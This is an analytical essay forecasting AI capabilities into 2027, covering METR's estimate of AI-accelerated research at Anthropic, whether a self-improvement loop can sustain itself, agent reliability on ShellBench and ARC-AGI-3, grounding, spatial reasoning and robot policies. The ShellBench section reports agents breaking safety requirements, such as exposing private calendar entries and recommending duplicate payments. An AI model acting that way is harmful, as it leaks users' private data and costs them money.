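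Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods are far from independent. The labour-uplift and automation methods extend Anthropic's own figures, and one version of the ECI method uses the same staff estimates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated Anthropic's automation data. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of the year, but this adds little evidence because it relies on the same data.

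The full model gives the earliest date and is probably the least reliable of the six. Lifland and colleagues took their existing model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

Filtering makes the forecast depend on a small, unusual share of the simulations. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November, so filtering discards at least 96% of his simulations. It also won't correct any error in the model's structure. The forecasters looked for reasons why the model had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

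A result this surprising is also some evidence that the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.7-fold speedup a 4% chance, and thinks that METR would report one 90% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it were not. After reading the report, the forecaster should believe in it with probability

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.90}{0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.96 \times 0.15} = 20\%$$

The 90% and 15% are invented, and Lifland and colleagues may have good reasons to trust METR more than their own old model. But their new dates depend on the measurement being roughly right. With the 1.4-fold figure that includes other companies' models, the same 80% share would mean AI caused only about a 1.3-fold speedup.

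### Spending and catching up

Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more money to spend on researchers, data and chips. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year.

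METR's confident statement covers only training compute, but most computing power in AI research is used for other things. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. METR saw Anthropic's staff numbers and other records, so it presumably allowed for such things in its 80% figure. Outsiders can't see how, so it seems wise to treat 80% as near the top of the plausible range.

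If money explains more of the speedup than METR thinks, progress could still be fast in 2027. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in late November, in what could be the largest such sale ever, which would give it more to spend. Better AI models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. But an acceleration that comes from spending continues only if spending grows faster and faster, which no company can keep up for long.

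Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind its competitors can adopt methods they have already found, and for a while its scores will rise faster than the best scores in the industry. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as a reason why its estimate could be too high. The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included fits this explanation. So does the ECI's growth since August 2025, which on OpenAI's figures is only 17% faster than Epoch's rate since late 2024.

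The catch-up explanation also has a weakness. Anthropic's best public model is now one of the top two on the ECI, which leaves little to catch up with, but its newest internal models continue the faster trend. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. They may, but outsiders can't test them. For the industry as a whole, 1.4 is probably a better starting point than 1.9.

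### Productivity estimates from staff and code

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Such answers can be wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

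A huge personal gain is at least compatible with a modest gain for the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In standard economic models, if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the cost also shows how strongly output depends on it. Making labour 12 times as productive would then raise total research effort by a factor of

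$$12^{1/3} \approx 2.3$$

If the true gain is fourfold, the factor is 1.6. Both factors are within the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic's overall pace, so the polls don't narrow that range much.

The amount of code is easier to measure than productivity, but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when an agent can write a thousand lines for almost nothing. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with him.

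### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was too weak for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no people or chips. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that they study the loop because they want to forecast capabilities, and so need to know whether to expect an acceleration. Their condition is

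$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, with the growth of research effort, g_R. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The last term, about 6.5, is how strongly the ECI responds to more efficient algorithms. At that value, one extra ECI point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. The middle term is how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term has to be more than about 1/6.5, or 15%.

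New ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency does just to keep progress steady. Each ECI point gained makes the next ones harder to reach, and making up for that takes about 15% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the better model supplies about 9%, so the rest has to come from people and chips.

Both numbers behind this result are uncertain. The 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, with all the problems of such reports, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the effect has been rising. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they cite one estimate of tenfold. With that figure, the first term is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%, so the conclusion reverses. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by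 coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown much more than threefold, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A loop that can't sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, provided that companies keep adding people and chips. With the paper's figures, the product is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. An extra 1% of research effort from outside the loop eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. The better model that results adds another 0.59% of effort, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on. The total is

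$$\frac{1}{1-0.59} \approx 2.4$$

so the loop eventually multiplies the original effort about 2.4 times. This is a rough calculation that leaves out training compute, and the full effect would take time to build up. It does show that METR's twofold acceleration and the September paper can both be right. Since leading companies have been expanding their staff two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, a forecast of faster progress in 2027 doesn't need a loop that runs without them.

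### Faster progress on narrower skills

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader ones. The difference matters because AI only has to get better at improving algorithms to sustain the loop in which it speeds up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. They think progress could plausibly accelerate in mathematics, coding and the optimisation of training, but hardly at all in work whose results are harder to check.

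Such an acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model has two parts, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement brings the total only to 50.5. The part that AI can't improve now uses nearly all the computing power, so progress slows until AI can help with that part too. Some parts can also be improved only up to a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

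The benchmarks may also understate progress, since METR says that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. But METR's tests in November found much weaker performance on tasks that call for judgement. If a forecaster expects AI to speed up its own development in 2027, it makes sense to apply the full speedup to forecasts about mathematics and well-specified code, and only part of it to forecasts about office work.

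## Brittleness and inconsistent performance

Faster progress would raise the average share of tasks that agents complete, but an employer also needs to know whether an agent that did a job well once will do it well again. An agent may get different results on identical runs. It may also fail when someone rewords the request, changes the software around it, or gives it an unfamiliar kind of task. People often call all of these problems brittleness, but models are improving on them at different rates. In 2026, models improved enormously on unfamiliar tasks, at least in games, but even the best still couldn't reliably repeat their successes on everyday errands.

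### Different results on identical runs

The usual measure of repeatability is pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ, then over N tasks

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

An agent that always completes five of ten tasks, completes four half the time and never completes the last has an average success rate of 70%. Its pass^3, the average chance of completing a task on all three of three runs, is (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.125 + 0)/10, or 55%. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would have the same average but a pass^3 of 34%.

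The measure comes from tau-bench, which simulates customer-service jobs such as refunds and booking changes. According to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, the best agents at the time, now long out of date, completed fewer than half of its retail tasks in a single run and fewer than a quarter in all eight runs.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. The team started with about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share, grouped them by topic, and had a model write a typical scenario for each of the 233 largest coherent groups. Developers turned these scenarios into 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Each task has a realistic workspace of emails, calendars and receipts. The median workspace has 188 files, and some files are outdated or contradictory. Each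 task was reviewed by four people other than its author. In November the team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. They made three identical attempts at each combination, for 53,100 runs in total.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed all three attempts in 48.8% of cases and at least one in 75.1%. With OpenAI's Codex, its most consistent harness, it passed all three in 54.7% of cases.

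If Astra had the same 62.5% chance on every task, it would have passed all three attempts only 24% of the time and at least one 95% of the time. Its actual results look more like those of an agent that always passes 44% of the tasks, passes 35% of them half the time and never passes the other 21%. This simple model reproduces both of Astra's actual three-run figures and gives an average of 62%. Under it, pass^k would level off near 44% as the number of required runs increased.

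Some of the inconsistency comes from the grader. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that produced the same good work three times could therefore miss a perfect score. The judge may also be too strict, since human graders confirmed 186 of the 198 passes they checked but only 64 of the 80 fails.

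A submission must also meet every criterion to pass, which is a strict standard. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the choice. Without the criteria on naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's average rises to 74.7%. These omissions would annoy a user much less than a booking at a closed restaurant, so 48.8% probably understates how often Astra gives a usable answer three times in a row.

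Safety failures are more worrying. Across all runs, 15.7% broke at least one safety requirement, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. Astra's rate was 9.4%. Even among attempts that got everything else right, 9.9% failed on safety. In a task about freight bills, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. But some of the requirements partly measure completeness. In the tasks chosen for release, the requirement that agents failed most often concerned a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and agents also failed it if they said nothing about the pickup. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents do something dangerous.

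Other tests that require repeated success give broadly similar numbers. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in all five runs on 52% of routine business tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The tests differ too much for the gap between these figures to measure progress.

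### More time, more chances to fail

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

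$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where h, the half-life, is the same as the 50% horizon. One would expect this if a task were a chain of steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the whole.

To find the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p, one solves for t:

$$t_p = h \cdot \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

If an agent's success rate decays with task length at a constant half-life, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

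Measured ratios are usually larger than Ord's model predicts. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 11 times its 80% horizon, while the model predicts three times. In the horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's task records, the ratio is about four in March 2026 and eight in October. Ord's model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. It predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks and 0.3% of 40-hour tasks, while METR's fitted logistic curve gives 80% and 22%.

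Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, which is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones (0.9¹⁵).

One reason for the mismatch is that agents can notice and repair mistakes, so an early error need not make them fail. Ord observed that people's success rate falls more slowly with task length than his model implies, perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes. Another reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate, but across the mixture the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 43 minutes, a ratio of nearly seven. Ord's model may therefore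 be right about individual tasks even though a single half-life doesn't describe a whole benchmark.

Forecasts of high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the 50% horizon reaches 12 working weeks at the end of 2027, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of seven hours, while a logistic curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5 gives 11 minutes. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because hardly anyone measures success at that level. To be 95% sure that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row on tasks of similar length. METR's TH1.1 suite had fewer than 300 tasks across all lengths.

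### Small changes in wording or setting

Researchers often test for brittleness by altering problems that models can already solve. In the best-known early example, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that adding one irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems cut models' accuracy by up to 65%.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025), a more rigorous test, modified 279 of the hardest problems in a popular mathematics benchmark. Each problem was rewritten in two versions, one that the original method could still solve and one changed just enough that it couldn't. On the second version, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the original problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. The models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

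That is a weakness, but the altered problems may also have been harder, and a person would do worse on harder problems too. Both models are about two years old, and systems that now produce new proofs in research mathematics are unlikely to fail on the same problems. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to test for brittleness than as evidence of how brittle models will be in 2027.

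More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested agents by running each task five times, rewording the instructions, and deliberately breaking some of the tools. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning disrupted them more. Unlike a tool failure, a misread request produces no error message to alert the agent.

Changing the harness can also lower an agent's score. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it left no files in 19% of runs. GPT-6 Astra fell from 65.3% to 55.4% between the same two harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better in Claude Code than in Pi, so neither harness is better for every model. Averaged over models, the five harnesses differed by less than three points. A firm that chooses a model by its published score could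 lose ten points or more by running it in a different harness, so it would need to test the exact combination it plans to use.

Simple questions are another useful check, because a competent person would get nearly all of them right however they were worded. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a new benchmark that tests whether models can correctly answer 544 elementary text and image prompts, and slight variations of them, every time. In one, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google says leading models have made significant progress on the test in six months. It is also holding a competition, open until 15 December, to find everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so it presumably expects that some exist.

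### Unfamiliar tasks

The strongest argument that AI would remain brittle used to be that models rely on patterns from training and fail on really new tasks. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test this. The first two versions consist of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

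ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal, so the player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, and plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that people with no preparation solved every game. The benchmark compares a model's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players:

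$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

The table shows the scores ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, obtained in its standard harness. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

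| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By either figure, the record rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Squaring the action ratio exaggerates the later part of this rise, because a model that already solves a level gains a lot by solving it in fewer moves. But the squaring can't explain the early part, because models at launch solved almost nothing.

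The same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a different harness, Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. At medium effort, the gap in scores was wider, with 38.6% in the standard harness and 98.4% in Provider Adapter.

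Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the gap is a reason to discount the higher figure. Whether that is fair depends on what the harness supplies. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built for it, then 0% on an unfamiliar game. The designers of that harness had supplied the strategy. The Provider Adapter supplies memory, so the model still has to work out how a new game works.

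Chollet made a similar distinction after OpenAI reported that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general-purpose settings open to all of a company's customers are fair, but that harnesses built for the benchmark are not. The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant for forecasting what AI can do in practice, while 62.7% is better for comparing companies. The gap is a sign that performance is sensitive to the settings, but developers can fix that weakness without a new model.

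Companies may have trained for this kind of game, which is a better reason for doubt. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The model's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder notes that this pattern fits training on the genre, although the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

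ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 a limited test in closed environments and doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Even so, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, scored 100% and that users complained about its faults.

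After these results, a task's novelty alone is not a good reason to forecast that AI will fail at it in 2027. But the model that nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 was still inconsistent, succeeding on all three attempts at fewer than half of ShellBench's errands. In a game, every move produces a visible response, so a player with a wrong theory soon finds out. An assistant that overlooks an email about a closed restaurant gets no feedback until somebody goes there. If this is the main difference between the two tests, brittleness should persist longest where mistakes stay hidden, and the novelty of the task should matter much less.

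### Is reliability catching up?

Over the 18 months that Rabanser and colleagues examined, accuracy improved substantially but reliability improved only modestly. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* reports that models from all three major providers had similar problems, with consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The gains varied by benchmark, according to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, and an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service.

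This finding is easy to over-interpret, because an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score. On a single task, the score falls from 1 to 0 as the success rate rises from 0 to 50%, and returns to 1 only when the rate reaches 100%. Models that are starting to succeed at many new tasks some of the time will therefore look less consistent, even though they have become more useful. The study also ended in February 2026, before most of the models discussed here existed.

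Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because consistent failure earns nothing. ShellBench can't show a trend over time, but it does show how repeatability differs between weaker and stronger models:

| Model | Single attempts passed | All three passed | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
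| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |

The last column shows the share of a model's successes that came from tasks it passed all three times. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, average success rises by 15 percentage points, and success on all three attempts rises by 18. If later models follow the same pattern, repeatability on a fixed set of tasks will improve at least as fast as average success once the average is above about 50%.

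On that basis, the best agent at the end of 2027 will probably pass more than 70% of ShellBench's tasks in all three runs, although grading noise may keep it well below 100%. A forecast of 99% reliability on ordinary office work, the standard required for payroll, is much harder to support. Running 100 tasks three times each is too small a test to establish that level of reliability, even if an agent passes every run.

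## Grounding in the physical world and in the facts of a situation

An assistant that overlooks an email and books a closed restaurant has a grounding problem as well as a reliability problem, because its plan doesn't fit the facts. Some critics trace such failures to learning mostly from text, which leaves out much of what people know about objects, places and the organisations they work in. They expect models that learn this way to keep struggling with these things even as their mathematics improves. The evidence from 2026 only partly supports the critics. The best model has nearly caught up with people in spatial reasoning, but robots still do badly at tasks they haven't practised, and agents still don't learn a job the way a new colleague does.

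### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a machine that only relates them to other symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells his best-known illustration, in which someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word in a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The definition contains only more Chinese words, and looking those up leads to still more, so the person never learns what any of them mean. A Chinese speaker can use the same dictionary, but only because they already know what words in it mean. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's description of the machine's meanings, which would be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

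*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out Harnad's solution, which was to connect some symbols to the senses in steps. The senses first produce a likeness of an object. The system then reduces many likenesses to the features that separate one category from another. The name of such a category is grounded, and other words can get their meaning from combinations of grounded words. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

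He was writing about programs that handle symbols by explicit rules, which language models don't do. But in *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) argued that ChatGPT still lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding", so its words have no connection of their own to the things they refer to.

Others think text might be enough. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the right patterns of words appearing together, if the world caused them in the right way, could ground a model's words without any senses. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that people did the grounding when they wrote the text, so the models avoid the problem without solving it. Roboticists took Harnad's approach. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models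 on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Roy simulated robots learning language through sight and hearing, and Steels considered the problem solved to some extent.

A forecaster does not need to resolve most of this dispute. GPT-6 Astra takes images as well as text and can operate a robot, so it has at least some of the connection to the world that Harnad asked for. No test in 2027 could show whether its words therefore mean something to it, because a system with real understanding and one without it could give identical answers.

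A weaker, testable claim is that a model which matches people on written problems will do clearly worse when success depends on where things are, on what happens when something touches them, or on how a particular workplace runs. If that is right, gaps of these kinds should remain at the end of 2027, even after scores on written problems have risen further.

### Seeing and spatial reasoning

In the broadest comparison, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 34 visual capabilities in September. One of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already available in March, so its scores give a rough idea of how fast each gap is closing. The last column below shows how much of the gap between Gemini's score and the human score GPT-6 Astra has closed.

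| Capability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Humans | Gap made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 84.2 | 96.0 | 95.8 | all |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D or across several views | 66.8 | 89.6 | 94.1 | 84% |
| Locating a described object in 3D | 59.4 | 73.8 | 95.0 | 40% |
| Counting | 78.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 27% |
| Recognising what an image shows | 69.6 | 77.0 | 98.9 | 25% |
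| Microscopy and pathology | 14.1 | 23.8 | 82.0 | 14% |

Because the two models come from different companies, the last column doesn't isolate six months' progress. The order of the rows is more informative. Astra gained most on tasks that a model can solve by reasoning, and least on those that only require it to see accurately. Models are also weak at measurement. When they had to reconstruct a 3D scene from several views, even the best made errors about 2.3 times as large as a specialised program's.

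Human scores also require careful interpretation. On one set of medical images, the human reference score is only 45.5, compared with 86.0 for Astra. The human score presumably reflects who took the test more than what a good radiologist can do.

Other benchmarks from the same months show much wider gaps. On *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict spatial changes, people scored 87.2% and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. On *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 87.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0. The hardest tasks were broadly similar in the two tests. Models did worst on *SpaceCast-Bench* when they had to reason from an object's position instead of the camera's, and the widest gap on *Show, Don't Tell*, 51 points, was on tasks that required taking another perspective.

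*StateSight* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with 30 people on three tasks that involved reconstructing a spatial arrangement. GPT-5.5 scored 59%, 33% and 28%, while people's scores fell much less from task to task. Both models missed 16 of the 22 items that people found hardest, but they also both missed 5 of the 19 that people found easy. Those five failures are better evidence of a weakness specific to the models.

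The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between these results and Astra's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are older than Astra, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. Running Astra or its successors on *SpaceCast-Bench* would be an easy way to check whether the 29-point gap remains.

Models have also improved quickly at reasoning about physical causes. *CaveBench* (2026) tests how well models infer a physical explanation from observations, in 20 tasks that cover motion, heat, electromagnetism, sound and light. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 20 out of 100, GPT-6 Luna 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol 68. The Luna models are smaller than Sol, so part of the rise comes from size. Sol scored 100 on five tasks but 0 on two, one in sound and one in light, and GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored no more than 10 on either. The models may share a real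 weakness, or the two tasks may be faulty.

The gap in spatial reasoning is closing, and by the end of 2027 the best model will probably match people on most of today's spatial tests. The gap in plain recognition is closing too slowly for models to match people by then. If models keep gaining 7 points every six months, as they did between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Astra, they will reach the human score around March 2028. That projection rests on only two models, but in late 2027 an AI seems more likely to misread a cluttered photograph than to make a mistake navigating a floor plan.

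### How a robot turns images into movement

Engineers call the program that controls a robot a policy. The main kind today is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a typical set-up, a single arm with a gripper and two cameras, one on the wrist and one watching from the side. At each decision the policy computes a short series of movements:

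$$(a_t,\ a_{t+1},\ \ldots,\ a_{t+24}) = \pi(o_t,\ \ell)$$

Here oₜ is the pair of images at time t, ℓ is the instruction, such as "press the top-left button", and each a is one small movement of the arm or gripper. The robot carries out all 25 movements, takes new images and repeats. A task with a limit of 800 movements therefore allows about 32 decisions. Longer series save computing time, but they make the robot act for longer on old images.

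The policy learns mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times while a computer records the images and movements, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements from similar images. Developers usually start with recordings of many tasks and robots, then train further on demonstrations of the exact task they want, a step that matters a great deal.

A general model such as GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot, but it is far too slow to direct every movement. Instead, a fast policy can propose movements for the general model to review before the robot acts, or the general model can specify a position for the robot's hand and leave ordinary control software to work out the joint angles.

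### Developers' own robot tests

Three developers tested their policies on real robots in the second half of 2026. The rival in the table is a widely used policy that each team ran on the same tasks.

| Developer's policy | Test | Success | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X-World* (2026) | 6 tasks, 120 trials | 81.7% | π0.5: 45.0% |
| *WLA³* (2026) | 6 tasks with changed object positions, lighting and backgrounds | 81.9% | π0.5: 66.2% |
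| *LM-X* (2026) | 7 tasks on 4 robots, 140 trials | 73.5% | GR00T N1.7: 50.7% |

The developers' own policy won each time, as one would expect when developers choose the tasks. The same rival, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, scored 45% in one test and 66% in another, so scores from different laboratories aren't comparable. The samples are also small. The lowest result for any task in *X-World* was 15 successes in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 53 to 89%.

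More importantly, every policy in both *WLA³* and *LM-X* received further training on demonstrations of the tasks it would face. *WLA³* did change the positions, lighting and background, which is a fair test of some everyday variation. But a stranger's kitchen would differ much more, with cupboards that stick and kinds of jar the robot had never seen. A success rate also doesn't show how often a person had to step in, which a household would want to know.

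### Tests without practice

Robots succeed much less often on tasks they haven't been trained to do. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general robot policies, including π0.5, on tasks that require everyday common sense, with no training on those tasks. No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and success was close to zero on tasks that required understanding how a space could be used. Policies with different designs tended to fail in the same ways, which suggests a shared problem, such as the training data.

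*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the best independent test of a frontier model. The research team is separate from OpenAI, though the project page is on the website of SenseNova, the AI brand of the Chinese company SenseTime. The team tested Astra on 12 sets of simulated tasks, from moving objects on a table to household chores and navigation, without training the model itself.

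Astra could instead study the recorded demonstrations beforehand and write itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. On four tasks, these packages raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. At the normal time limit, Astra matched or beat the best published result in most of the 12 settings.

The team also let Astra take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, whose tasks often need precise work with two arms, this roughly tripled its success rate to 81.9%, because Astra detected failed movements and tried something else. This is impressive for a general model, but under the usual limit Astra failed almost three times in four.

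Extra time and demonstrations are much harder to get outside a simulator, because a real robot that keeps trying may break something or wear out, and demonstrations are expensive to collect. The team tested Astra on eight real robot configurations, including a humanoid and a wheeled machine with an arm. It did well at grasping objects on a table and moved its camera to get a better view, but soft objects, precise contact and long tasks remained difficult. Even simple tasks took far more time and money than a business would accept.

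Astra made some mistakes because it lost track of the facts. It often couldn't tell whether an action had worked or why it had failed. In a prototype test where the simulated world kept moving while the model was thinking, Astra sometimes acted on a scene that had already changed, and it could leave a refrigerator open because it had moved on to the next step.

An AI can also act in the physical world by instructing people. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, AI help did not significantly improve novices' success at physical laboratory work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so today's models may help more, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to infer success in the laboratory from good answers on a written test.

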